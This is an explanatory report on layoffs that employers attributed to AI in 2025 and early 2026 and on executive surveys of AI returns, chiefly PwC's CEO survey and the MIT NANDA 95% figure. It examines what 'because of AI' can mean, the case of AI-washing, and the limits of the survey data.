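# What executive surveys said about AI returns, and the layoffs employers attributed to AI in 2026

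## What the surveys measure and what "laid off because of AI" can mean

In 2025 and 2026 a growing number of employers named artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason for cutting jobs. Companies lay people off because they missed targets, overhired or lost a big client, but many had begun to highlight AI instead, according to the Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026). In January and February 2026 two large surveys showed that most companies had so far seen little or no gain from AI. The accounting and consulting firm PwC had surveyed 4,454 chief executives, and a group of economists had surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Commentators asked how AI could be replacing workers at companies that had gained so little from it. The answer depends on what an employer means by cutting jobs "because of AI" and which kind of gain the researchers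 asked about.

### Four meanings of an AI-attributed job cut

An AI-attributed job cut is one for which the employer itself names AI as a reason, whether or not AI does the work. An employer who gives that reason may mean any of four things, and an invented company can stand for each:

- AI now does the work. A travel agency dismisses ten booking clerks after a chatbot has handled most of their bookings for half a year.
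- The employer expects AI to do the work later (an anticipatory cut). An insurer dismisses forty claims handlers in March because it hopes to have software reading claims by the following spring.
- The employer needs the money for AI (a cut to fund AI spending). A software company closes its events team and spends the salaries on chips, though no AI system will ever run an event.
- AI is a more welcome explanation than the real one. A retailer that hired too many head-office staff in a boom year tells investors that AI has made it leaner.

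A survey of financial returns is directly relevant only to the travel agency's case. If the chatbot does the clerks' work for less than their wages, the agency's costs fall, and its chief executive should notice. The insurer has no gain to report yet because its software isn't running. The software company has just raised its AI spending and may wait years for a return. The retailer would have laid people off whether its AI was making or losing money.

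Real announcements often resemble the insurer's when read closely. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, observed in Fortune (2026) that a headline may attribute layoffs to AI while the company's own words are closer to "We expect that AI will cover this work." Cuts made in anticipation of AI seem to be common. Rumage (2026), in *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*, cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI efficiencies and 29% said they were hiring fewer people than normal. Only 2% reported large staff reductions because of AI they had put to use. The 60% and the 2% are not directly comparable, since the first includes cuts of any size and the second only large ones, but the gap is wide enough that anticipation probably accounts for more of the cuts than AI already in use.

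Cuts to fund AI spending are easier to document because some companies openly give this reason. CBS News (2026) reported that some technology firms say they are shifting spending from labour to AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for April that whether or not individual jobs are being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is".

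A company may blame AI for layoffs because the real reason would look worse. Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, told Rumage that AI is "the least bad reason companies can use". A company that blames tariffs risks an attack from the Trump administration, and one that admits to falling sales may see investors sell its stock. Blaming AI makes the same layoffs look forward-thinking. J. P. Gownder of the market research firm Forrester says in The Daily Upside that the explanation makes a company sound so innovative that it no longer needs the people. In a Resume.org survey that Rumage also cites, nearly 60% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI's role in job cuts or reduced hiring because people view it more favourably than financial constraints. That doesn't mean they invented AI's role, and some may have had AI systems that did part of the work.

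The layoffs at Snap, the social media company, show how hard it can be to tell whether AI caused a job cut. Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April 2026, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology counters that an activist investor had been campaigning for cost cuts, and that Snap had lost money in every full year since going public in 2017. It adds that the cuts included 150 jobs of various kinds in the augmented reality division, whereas AI-driven cuts should have fallen chiefly on programming. The mix of jobs is better evidence than the investor's pressure, which would also give the company a motive to replace staff with AI if it could.

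### AI-washing

"AI washing" originally meant overstating how much AI a company or its products use. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) likens it to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its care for the environment. Forrester extended the term to job cuts. Its *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* defines AI washing as attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation, and says many companies announcing AI layoffs have no "mature, vetted AI applications ready to fill those roles". Fortune (2026) applies the term to two practices: using AI to justify layoffs that have other causes, and laying people off too early, in anticipation of gains from AI.

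Applied to layoffs, AI-washing means blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons, or made before any AI system can do the work. This definition covers some employers who are not lying. An insurer that cuts claims staff and cites AI because it sincerely expects its software to work next year is AI-washing, as is a retailer that blames AI to hide its overhiring. Evidence that a company had no working system when it made cuts it blamed on AI is therefore enough to show AI-washing but not dishonesty, and critics of the layoffs sometimes conflate the two.

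### Revenue, costs, productivity and headcount

"Gain from AI" is about as loose a phrase as "because of AI". Researchers have asked companies about at least five outcomes: revenue (what customers pay the company), costs (what the company pays out), return on AI investment (the financial gain from AI relative to what the AI cost), labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) and headcount (the number of people employed). PwC asked chief executives whether AI had changed their revenue or their costs, which is looser than asking about return on investment because they didn't have to compare the gain with what the AI cost. The four-country survey measured labour productivity as the volume of sales per employee.

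One company can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a firm with 100 employees, each costing $80,000 a year, sells $20 million of services and has total costs of $18 million. It pays $600,000 a year for an AI system that takes over the work of five support staff and lets them go, which saves $400,000. Sales and prices don't change.

| Outcome | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
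| Revenue | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total costs | $18 million | $18.2 million |
| Headcount | 100 | 95 |
| Sales per employee | $200,000 | about $210,500 |
| Annual gain or loss on the AI | none | loss of $200,000 |

AI has replaced five people at this firm. Its chief executive would still answer truthfully that AI had brought in no extra revenue and had raised costs, while an economist measuring sales per employee would record a gain of about 5%. If the firm had instead kept all 100 people and used AI to sell $21 million of services, revenue and productivity would both have risen without any job losses.

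Findings on one outcome therefore don't carry over to the others. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), concludes that AI's effect on overall employment is probably small and that its effect on worker productivity is mixed but generally positive. In S&P Global's (2026) worldwide survey, purchasing managers forecast a slight net fall in employment from AI investment over the following year. Their forecast doesn't show whether the investment will earn a return.

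Fieldwork is the period in which researchers collect a survey's answers, often months before they publish, so results that appear in February may describe the previous autumn. Weighting means counting some answers more than others so that the total better represents a population, for instance by counting small firms' answers more if too few of those firms replied.

### How the Challenger count works

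Most figures for AI-attributed job cuts in the United States come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and stated reason. Outside accounts of where its data come from differ. According to the blog Statistical Ideas (2014), the firm compiles its table from company news, while the exchange operator CME Group (2026) says the figures are based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments.

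AI first appeared as a reason for job cuts in the figures for May 2023, according to *The A.I. job culling has already begun* (Shin, 2023). The *Challenger Report* published in December 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025) lists it alongside restructuring, closings, and market and economic conditions. Each job cut counts under only one reason, but the reasons overlap. If a company reorganises its departments around AI, the resulting cuts could reasonably count under either AI or restructuring.

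The AI category also mixed different meanings from early on. Constantz (2024), in *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May*, reported that it included both cuts where the technology had replaced tasks and cuts that freed up money to hire people with AI experience. The file-storage company Dropbox, for example, let staff go to make room for hires with AI skills. Chegg, a homework-help site, cut jobs after AI products had undercut its business. This case fits none of the four meanings, because other companies' AI caused the job losses, and a question about Chegg's own returns from AI would not have revealed them.

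Challenger, Gray & Christmas classifies job cuts by the employer's wording, as two cases from the summer of 2026 show. The firm's *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) describes a 7% staff reduction at the payments company Visa, which Visa attributed to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. The firm classed those cuts as AI. In the same month Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions in utilization review (checking whether care is necessary and covered) after adopting new software from the company Datavant. The nurses' union said that AI was replacing them, and hospital leaders called that description misleading. Because the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, the firm filed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". The AI total therefore included cuts based on an expectation about AI but excluded a case in which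 software may have taken over the work.

The "possibly AI" category is too small to change the overall picture for 2025. To get a deliberately high estimate, the economics blog Econbrowser (2026) counted all of that year's "technological update" cuts as AI cuts. This raised AI's share of announced cuts from about 4.5% to 6.2%.

A second limit, as EconoFact's *Were announced layoffs in October 2025 the highest for any October* (2025) warns, is that announced cuts may differ from the layoffs that follow. CME Group cautions that the announced cuts may include vacant posts, that companies may shrink by not replacing people who leave, and that some cuts may never take place. The count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas also misses jobs that a company sheds in small batches over a long period, and the firm does not adjust it for the season. When a company announces a range or a plan that runs over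 several years, the firm records the announced figure. For example, Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, in *Challenger Report*).

Still, Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026) found that past Challenger figures help predict layoffs in the official US data, beyond what past layoffs alone would predict (economists call this Granger causality). The result was significant at the 1% level, using quarterly figures and leaving out the pandemic. The test covers total announcements, so it supports the count as an early sign of layoffs but provides no evidence about the reasons employers give.

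Those reasons are the weakest part of the count as evidence of what AI is doing to jobs. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the tally relies on the reasons employers choose to give, and nobody has separately checked why each job was cut. The count can be too low or too high. In early 2024 Andy Challenger told Constantz that the AI figure was "certainly undercounting", because any company that mentioned AI drew headlines for a month and most preferred to stay quiet. By late 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI is the Reason*, large firms had become much more willing to say that AI was letting them eliminate staff. A rise in the count alone therefore can't show whether AI is eliminating more jobs or more companies are willing to say so.

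Even honest layoff announcements would miss many of AI's effects on jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) lists four omissions: vacancies that a company leaves unfilled, new jobs inside the same company, jobs lost at rivals outcompeted by early adopters of AI, and new businesses.

Employers also give different reasons to different audiences. Since March 2025, New York State has let them cite "technological innovation or automation" in legally required layoff notices. Rumage reports that Wired looked at 160 companies that had filed these notices and found that none had selected that reason, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which had talked about AI efficiencies elsewhere.

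## Employers begin to cite AI for job cuts, 2025 to January 2026

In April 2025 Luis von Ahn, the chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, told staff in a memo that the company would be "AI-first". It would gradually stop using contractors for tasks that AI could handle, and a team could add people only if it couldn't automate more of its work. Duolingo posted the memo on LinkedIn, and it angered many users of the app. In May von Ahn wrote that he did not see AI as replacing employees and that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before. In August he told The New York Times that the company had never laid off a full-time employee.

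This clarification covered employees and did not change the policy on contractors. The memo comes closest to claiming that AI now does the work, although "gradually" suggests that AI could not yet handle everything the contractors did. Under a policy like Duolingo's, people can also lose their income without a layoff announcement, because the company only has to stop renewing contracts.

### Salesforce

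Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, made the plainest claim of 2025 that AI had replaced staff. On a podcast in late August, he said he had cut customer support from 9,000 people to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". Fortune (2025) described this as a change of position, since Benioff had earlier said that AI would not wipe out white-collar jobs.

Benioff said that AI was already doing the work. According to Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, he said that AI agents (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) had handled 1.5 million customer conversations, and that human staff had handled about as many, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores. If the total number of conversations had stayed the same, AI would have taken on about half of them, which is roughly in line with a 44% cut in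 staff. Support costs had fallen by only 17% since the start of the year, according to Shein (2025) in *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*. The AI agents cost money to run, and some of the staff may have left too recently for their pay to show up in the savings.

Salesforce did not withdraw the story, but it later told journalists that it had moved hundreds of employees into sales, professional services and other departments, so some of the 4,000 lost support jobs were not layoffs. In a widely shared LinkedIn post, a former employee accused Benioff of lying and wrote that the company's AI was "not ready for primetime". When analysts raised the matter on an earnings call, Benioff replied that it was hard for everybody "to get their head around what's possible" and described what the software could do for customers.

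That answer was partly a sales pitch, because Salesforce sells AI agents, called Agentforce, to other companies, and a support department that has shrunk by almost half is a good advertisement for them. Benioff's numbers may still be right. But critics also pointed to a rival, ServiceNow, which Mitchell says had kept its headcount steady while AI agents handled 75% of support queries. Even when AI takes over work, management still has to decide whether to cut staff or reassign them.

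### Amazon

Amazon's layoffs raised the question of AI's role as much as any other company's, though Amazon mostly denied that AI was the reason. The suspicion goes back to a memo by its chief executive, Andy Jassy, which Amazon published in June 2025. Jassy wrote that the company had built or was building more than 1,000 services and applications using generative AI, a small fraction of what it would eventually build. He said Amazon would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others. "It's hard to know exactly where this nets out over time," he wrote, but he expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" in the next few years.

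In the memo, Jassy made a forecast but announced no layoffs. If Amazon had later dismissed people because of that forecast, the cuts would have been anticipatory.

In late October Amazon said it would eliminate about 14,000 corporate jobs. Beth Galetti, its head of personnel, explained the decision in a message to staff that Amazon also published. Most of the message concerns bureaucracy and layers of management. Galetti brought up AI to explain why Amazon was cutting jobs when it was doing well. She wrote that AI was "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet", that it let companies innovate much faster, and that Amazon needed a leaner organisation to keep up. She did not claim that an AI system would take over the 14,000 jobs. She also wrote of "shifting resources" towards Amazon's "biggest bets", which could include AI, though she didn't name them.

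Days later, an analyst on Amazon's (2025) third-quarter earnings call asked whether efficiencies from AI would allow the company to keep its headcount roughly flat. Jassy said that the layoffs were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", and that they weren't really driven by finances either. He attributed them to culture, saying that Amazon had grown so fast that it had too many layers, which weakened the people who did the actual work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* that the workforce grew from 798,000 in December 2019 to about 1.55 million in late 2025, including 350,000 people in corporate jobs.

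Jassy's explanation was compatible with Galetti's, although many people heard it as a retreat and it did put less emphasis on AI. A chief executive can want fewer managers because AI has made the market move faster, even if AI does none of the managers' work. Jassy ended his answer by saying that the technological change under way made it important to be lean. His "not right now" also did not contradict the June forecast.

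In January 2026 Jassy repeated the denial at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He told The Information that Amazon was not replacing laid-off workers with AI, and complained about "the pre-meeting for the pre-meeting for the meeting", according to *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (Nickelsburg, 2026). The following week the company cut another 16,000 corporate jobs, bringing the total to 30,000, or nearly 9% of its corporate workforce. Galetti's second message (Amazon, 2026) doesn't mention AI. She wrote that some teams had finished reorganising in October and others had only now done so.

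In an emailed statement quoted by Carrier Management (2026), Amazon said AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of these reductions", which implies that it may have been the reason for some of them. Two senior employees told Nickelsburg anonymously that managers expected people to use AI to make up for lost colleagues, and that a dashboard tracked how often they used it. Amazon denied that it considered AI use in evaluations. If the employees are right, AI was helping the remaining staff cope with the layoffs, which is different from causing them. N. Lee Plumb lost his job in January even though his role was to help his team adopt AI and, by his account, only five people in the company used its AI coding tool more than he did.

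Outside experts suggested that Amazon was cutting staff to free up money for data centres, though the company never gave this as its reason. Amazon did plan to raise capital spending by about 60% in 2026, to more than $200 billion (Zillman, 2026, *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*), so it had good reason to look for savings. But layoffs could pay for only a small part of that spending. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost Amazon $200,000 a year (an assumption, and probably not a low one), eliminating them all would save $6 billion a year, or about 3% of the planned total. The savings may have helped to reassure investors who worried about the spending.

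Amazon did not attribute most of these job cuts to AI. Andy Challenger similarly thought the January round had more to do with overhiring and removing organizational layers than with AI.

### HP, Pinterest and Dow

The computer and printer maker HP tied its job cuts to AI much more directly. With its annual results on 25 November 2025, HP (2025) announced a company-wide plan to improve productivity, products and customer satisfaction through "artificial intelligence adoption and enablement". By the end of its 2028 financial year, it expected the plan to eliminate 4,000 to 6,000 jobs worldwide and save about $1 billion a year. Chief executive Enrique Lores told investors that HP saw "a significant opportunity to embed AI" in the company, according to the Oman Observer.

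HP planned these cuts in anticipation of AI it had not yet embedded. It described embedding AI as an opportunity, and its schedule of about three years allows time for the software to arrive. The job figure is gross, so it doesn't account for people HP might hire in the meantime.

HP had other reasons to save money. Its earnings per share had fallen 5.7% over the year, its finance chief spoke of "recent cost headwinds", and its forecast for 2026 included added costs from US trade rules. HP might have cut some of these jobs anyway, though this doesn't prove that it used AI as a cover.

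On 27 January 2026, the image-sharing social network Pinterest announced that it would cut less than 15% of its staff, which Singh (2026), in *Pinterest cuts up to 15% jobs to redirect resources to AI*, calculates as fewer than 780 positions. Carrier Management judged Pinterest the most explicit company that month in attributing its layoffs to AI. In its regulatory filing, Pinterest wrote of "reallocating resources to AI-focused roles and teams", and in a separate statement it wrote of hiring "AI-proficient talent". The cut was meant to fund AI spending, at least partly on new employees, and Pinterest didn't say that AI would do the work of the people it dismissed. Interactive Brokers, which quotes the filing, adds that Pinterest expected restructuring charges of $35 million to $45 million and planned to give up office space.

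Two days later the chemical manufacturer Dow said it would eliminate about 4,500 jobs, 13% of its workforce. It attributed the cuts to a restructuring plan "utilizing AI and automation" to raise productivity and shareholder returns. According to Manufacturing Dive, the finance chief, Jeffrey Tate, also gave broader reasons, saying the programme would "radically simplify how we operate" and "reset our cost structure". Reuters' *Dow to cut 4,500 jobs, forecasts weak revenue amid sluggish demand* (2026) reports that Dow forecast first-quarter revenue below expectations on the same day, and that its shares fell 5.8% that morning. The weak forecast seems to have mattered more to investors than the mention of AI.

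Dow's statement is best understood as a forecast, because the plan was only starting and most of its benefits lay ahead. Dow may also have cited AI because it was a more welcome explanation for cuts that weak demand would have forced anyway. The announcement is consistent with both explanations, and each could be true of different jobs among the 4,500.

Dow published a timetable for the programme, aiming to add $500 million to operating earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) in 2026, another $1.2 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. It expected to spend $800 million to $1 billion in cash on the programme in 2026, more than the projected gain for that year. Much of the programme's total cost was severance pay.

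Not every employer cutting jobs in those weeks cited AI. The retailer Home Depot eliminated 800 corporate roles, and its spokesman said neither AI nor automation was the reason, according to Carrier Management. The travel site Expedia did mention AI, but the 162 technology workers it cut in Seattle included machine-learning scientists, which is odd for a company whose priority was AI. By 1 February the Oman Observer was listing Amazon, Pinterest and HP as companies that had linked job cuts to AI. It reported that Amazon had walked back the connection but mentioned no such change by Pinterest or HP.

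### The Challenger figures up to January 2026

Employers attributed few job cuts to AI for most of 2025, but the number jumped in October. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025) counted 31,039 AI-attributed cuts that month, a fifth of the 153,074 announced and second only to cost-cutting, at 50,437. Employers had attributed about 17,400 cuts to AI in the previous nine months combined. October accounted for more than half of the year's AI-attributed cuts.

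The October report doesn't list the companies behind the AI figure. Amazon announced its 14,000 cuts that month, and Galetti's message mentioned AI. If the AI figure includes those cuts, they make up 45% of it. Jassy rejected AI as the explanation before the report came out.

Job cuts attributed to AI fell to 6,280 in November, bringing the year's total so far to 54,694, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. HP's plan to cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs could account for most of the November figure. In December, employers attributed only 142 cuts to AI. The full-year total of 54,836 was about 4.5% of the 1.2 million job cuts that employers announced.

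The table compares AI with other reasons employers gave for job cuts, using the totals in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026). "DOGE" is the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's programme for shrinking the federal government.

| Stated reason | 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE actions | 293,753 | 0 |
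| Market and economic conditions | 253,206 | 28,392 |
| Closings | 191,480 | 12,738 |
| Restructuring | 133,611 | 20,044 |
| Cost-cutting | 81,392 | 3,832 |
| Artificial intelligence | 54,836 | 7,624 |
| Contract loss | 16,797 | 30,784 |
| Tariffs | 7,908 | 294 |
| All reasons, including those not listed | 1,206,374 | 108,435 |

Even excluding the DOGE cuts, which were a political decision about the federal workforce and its contractors, employers attributed only 6% of 2025 job cuts to AI. Through November, they had attributed 245,086 cuts to market and economic conditions, about four and a half times as many as to AI.

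Employers blamed tariffs for fewer than 8,000 job cuts in 2025, about a seventh of the number they attributed to AI, even though US import duties were a major worry for business that year. Tariffs raise costs and weaken demand, so a company hurt by them can honestly cite cost-cutting or market conditions instead. It may also prefer not to provoke the administration that imposed them. The figures therefore don't show that AI destroyed seven times as many jobs as tariffs did. HP reported both tariff costs and an AI plan in the same results, and linked its job cuts to the plan.

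Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an autumn 2025 study of Goldman Sachs investment bankers, which found that 11% of their corporate clients were actively laying people off because of AI. In technology, media and telecommunications, about a third were reducing headcount for that reason. These figures measure companies, whereas the Challenger count measures jobs, and the bankers' clients are not typical employers. Still, the findings are broadly consistent with the low overall share in the Challenger count and suggest that most companies were not yet cutting staff because of AI.

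In January 2026 employers attributed 7,624 job cuts to AI, 7% of the month's total. Amazon's 16,000 cuts can't be included, because they exceed the AI figure. Dow's 4,500 probably are, because the firm noted that Dow had cited AI and automation. If so, one chemical company made almost 60% of the AI-attributed cuts in the United States that month. When monthly totals are this small, one company's announcement can cause a large increase that looks like a trend.

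The delivery company UPS announced the largest cut in January, 30,000 jobs, as it reduced the number of parcels it carried for Amazon. The cut was unrelated to AI, and "contract loss" became the leading reason for job cuts that month. Andy Challenger said it was hard to tell how much AI was affecting layoffs, but that the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention it".

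## The PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives, January 2026

PwC published its 29th Global CEO Survey at Davos on 19 January 2026. PwC (2026) had asked 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories about growth, tariffs, cyber risk and AI, and 56% reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI over the previous 12 months. Commentators soon cited this figure against employers who had blamed AI for layoffs.

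PwC collected the answers between 30 September and 10 November 2025, so the 12 months it asked about ran roughly from autumn 2024 to autumn 2025. Amazon announced its first 14,000 job cuts while the survey was under way, and HP, Pinterest and Dow announced theirs after it ended.

Most of the chief executives ran companies much smaller than Amazon, HP, Salesforce and Dow. About 30% of the companies had annual revenue of up to $100 million, 35% had between $100 million and $1 billion, 22% had between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 6% had $10 billion or more. The top band, $25 billion or more, where those four companies would fall, made up 2% of the sample, or about 90 chief executives. Private companies made up 60% of the sample.

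PwC weighted the global figures by each country's gross domestic product (GDP), which prevents a small country with many respondents from distorting the total. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the answers of American chief executives count for about a quarter of the global result. The weighting doesn't adjust for company size. Within one country, the head of a $20 million firm counts as much as the head of a $200 billion one. The 56% is therefore a share of chief executives, and the share of workers or AI spending at companies without a gain could be quite different.

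With 4,454 responses, random sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points either way before weighting. Larger errors probably come from who agreed to take part and how they judged AI's effect on their company.

### How the figures fit together

PwC reports that 30% of chief executives had seen higher revenue from AI, 26% had seen lower costs and 22% had seen higher costs. Because 12% reported both higher revenue and lower costs, 44% reported at least one of these gains (30 + 26 − 12) and 56% reported neither.

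| Effect of AI in the past 12 months | Share of chief executives |
|---|---|
| Higher revenue and lower costs | 12% |
| Higher revenue, but not lower costs | 18% |
| Lower costs, but not higher revenue | 14% |
| Neither | 56% |

PwC's press release, *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026), puts the share of companies with only one of the two gains at 33%, while the table gives 32%. The difference is probably due to rounding. Some journalists missed the overlap between the two gains. Computing's *Corporate leaders question returns from heavy AI spending, research* describes the 26% as companies reporting "cost reductions alone", but the correct figure for that group is 14%.

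The 22% whose costs rose can't include any company whose costs fell, so each belongs either to the 18% with higher revenue only or to the 56% with no gain. The share of companies for which AI had raised costs without raising revenue is therefore between 4%, if every company in the 18% also had higher costs, and 22%, if none did. In either case, most of the 56% did not report a rise in costs.

### What "neither" means

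PwC summarised the 56% by writing that most chief executives "aren't yet seeing a financial return" from AI. The press release's wording, "no significant financial benefit", is closer to what they answered. In the UK results of the *29th CEO Survey*, published on PwC's British site, 74% of chief executives chose "little to no change" for AI's effect on revenue, and 60% chose it for costs. Only 21% said that AI had increased revenue, and PwC adds that many of those gains were small.

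The survey did not calculate returns, so a chief executive's answer does not show whether the company's AI investment was profitable. Suppose a company with costs of $1 billion buys an AI system for $500,000 and saves $2.5 million with it. It has earned back five times what it spent, but its total costs have fallen by only 0.2%, so its chief executive could accurately report little to no change and be counted in the 56%. Another company might spend $50 million on AI and gain $10 million in sales. It would be counted in the 44%, among the 30% with higher revenue, even though it had lost money on AI so far.

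The 56% can also include companies where AI has replaced people, such as the invented firm whose AI system took over five support jobs but cost more than it saved.

These answers are all judgements. If sales rise by 5% in a year when a company introduces AI, changes its prices and loses a competitor, the chief executive has to guess how much of the rise AI caused. An enthusiast may give AI too much credit, and someone who sees only company-wide totals may overlook a saving in one department. It isn't clear which error is more common.

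The previous year's survey suggests how AI can save time without raising revenue or profit. In that survey, 56% of chief executives said generative AI had helped their employees use their time more efficiently, but only 32% reported higher revenue and 34% higher profitability. Saved time raises revenue or profit only if the company sells more, pays for fewer hours or uses the time profitably in some other way. The 32% is close to the 30% in the 2026 survey, but the two questions covered different kinds of AI, so the small difference shouldn't be read as a decline.

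In that earlier survey, 13% of chief executives said generative AI had reduced their headcount in the previous 12 months, 17% said it had increased their headcount, and 65% reported little to no change.

Results also differed by industry. In technology, media and telecommunications, 38% of chief executives reported higher revenue from AI, so the weak global average describes that sector less well than others. Goldman Sachs bankers had found about a third of their clients in the same sector reducing headcount because of AI. In private equity, 82% of chief executives saw no effect on revenue and 64% saw none on costs. PwC did not weight these industry figures, so they are not strictly comparable with the global ones. When PwC (2026) returned to 351 of the chief executives in May and June 2026, the overall results had not changed much.

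The survey also found ordinary business reasons for cutting jobs. Only 30% of chief executives were very or extremely confident that their revenue would grow over the next year, down from 38% a year earlier, and 29% expected tariffs to reduce their profit margins. Keeping up with technology, including AI, was the biggest worry for 42%. A chief executive with both kinds of worry might well cut staff because of revenue or tariffs but talk to investors about technology.

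### How widely companies used AI

One explanation for the small gains is that most companies were not using AI much. PwC asked how far they had applied it in five areas of the business, and the shares answering "to a large or very large extent" were low in all of them:

| Area of the business | Applied AI to a large or very large extent |
|---|---|
| Demand generation (such as marketing and sales) | 22% |
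| Support services | 20% |
| Products, services and customer experiences | 19% |
| Direction setting (strategy) | 15% |
| Demand fulfilment (such as production and delivery) | 13% |

PwC also cites its 2025 survey of workers, in which only 14% said they used generative AI every day. A company can hardly save much on support staff if its support department barely uses AI. The 56% therefore includes both companies that used AI heavily without benefit and companies that had only just started, and the two groups have very different implications for what AI can do.

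PwC calls the 12% of companies with both gains the vanguard. It found that 44% of them had applied AI extensively to their products, services and customer experiences, compared with 17% of other companies.

Those percentages suggest that companies using AI extensively in their products were about three times as likely as the rest to report both gains, but nearly three-quarters of them did not. Out of 1,000 companies, 120 would be in the vanguard. About 53 of those would use AI extensively in their products, as would about 150 of the other 880. Of these roughly 203 heavy users, 26% achieved both gains, compared with about 8% of the remaining companies. More than half of the vanguard achieved both gains without using AI extensively in their products. These figures are rough because PwC adjusted its percentages for industry, size and location.

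### Do stronger "foundations" produce returns?

PwC attributes the difference between companies to what it calls AI foundations, which include technology that AI can be integrated into, a clear plan for AI projects, formal processes for managing risk and using AI responsibly, and a culture that encourages adoption. According to the press release, companies with strong foundations were three times more likely to report meaningful financial returns. Many companies seem to lack these foundations. Research Live's *AI investments yet to deliver benefits, CEOs report* notes that only 40% of chief executives thought they were investing enough in AI to meet their goals for it.

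The explanation is plausible, because an AI system that can't read a company's customer records won't help its sales staff much. But PwC asked about foundations and returns in the same survey, and a link between them doesn't show that one caused the other.

For some of its results, PwC used a statistical model to estimate how an outcome would change if a company altered one practice and everything else stayed the same. Most of these analyses adjusted for industry, company characteristics such as size and location, and chief executive characteristics such as time in the job. PwC says in its methodology that the method identifies causes only if its assumed causal model is correct, meaning that no omitted factor affects both the practice and the outcome.

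That is a lot to assume, because other things could affect both, most obviously good management. A well-run company tends to have orderly data and clear plans, and it would probably make more money from a new technology than a badly run competitor of the same size in the same industry. If that explains the link, a badly run company would gain little from writing an AI plan and a responsible-use policy.

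Returns may also come before foundations, the reverse of the order PwC suggests, because a company that has made money from its first AI projects has a reason to draw up a plan and pay for better systems. The same person answered both sets of questions, so a chief executive who is enthusiastic about AI may rate the company highly on both. Asking different people in each company and following the companies for several years would help to separate these explanations.

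According to the press release, companies that applied AI widely to products, services and customer experiences had profit margins nearly four percentage points higher than those that didn't. Here too, the more profitable companies may have had more to spend on AI.

PwC also has a commercial interest, since it sells advice on AI and advertises its AI services on the web page with the survey results. A finding that most companies have gained little, with a list of things to fix, is convenient for a consulting firm. The 56% is a simple tally of answers, so this interest is no reason to doubt it, but the claim that foundations produce the returns needs independent evidence.

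PwC supports its advice by citing "mounting evidence" that isolated AI projects often fail to deliver measurable value. An advance copy of the survey report links this passage to a 2025 report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the source of the most widely repeated figure about AI returns.

### The 95% figure from 2025

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI despite spending $30 billion to $40 billion on it. The report came from NANDA, a project that develops technical standards for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 the team interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

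The 95% seems to come from a chart that distinguishes general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, from AI tools built for a specific task:

| Type of AI | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Implemented it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Challapally and colleagues call the last figure a "95% failure rate", but 80% of the organisations had never piloted a task-specific tool. Among the 20% that had, a quarter succeeded. A pilot counted as a success only if users or executives described a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, pointed out that a project can miss that standard and still have earned something (quoted in Raynovich, 2025, *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*). Werbach could find no further support for the 95% in the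 report, and called on NANDA to release its data or retract it.

The press still repeated the figure widely. In August Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of AI pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, and gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, more than twice the numbers in the report. Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the story contributed to a fall in technology shares. At the time, readers had to request the report through an online form.

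Wiblin suggests that the 5% probably represents two or three of the 52 organisations interviewed. If it was three, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 16%, even if the team had chosen the organisations at random, which it hadn't. Wiblin prefers a more favourable figure, that a quarter of pilots succeeded, but this would also mean only two or three successes, out of about ten pilots. That is too few to show whether AI pilots usually go well or badly.

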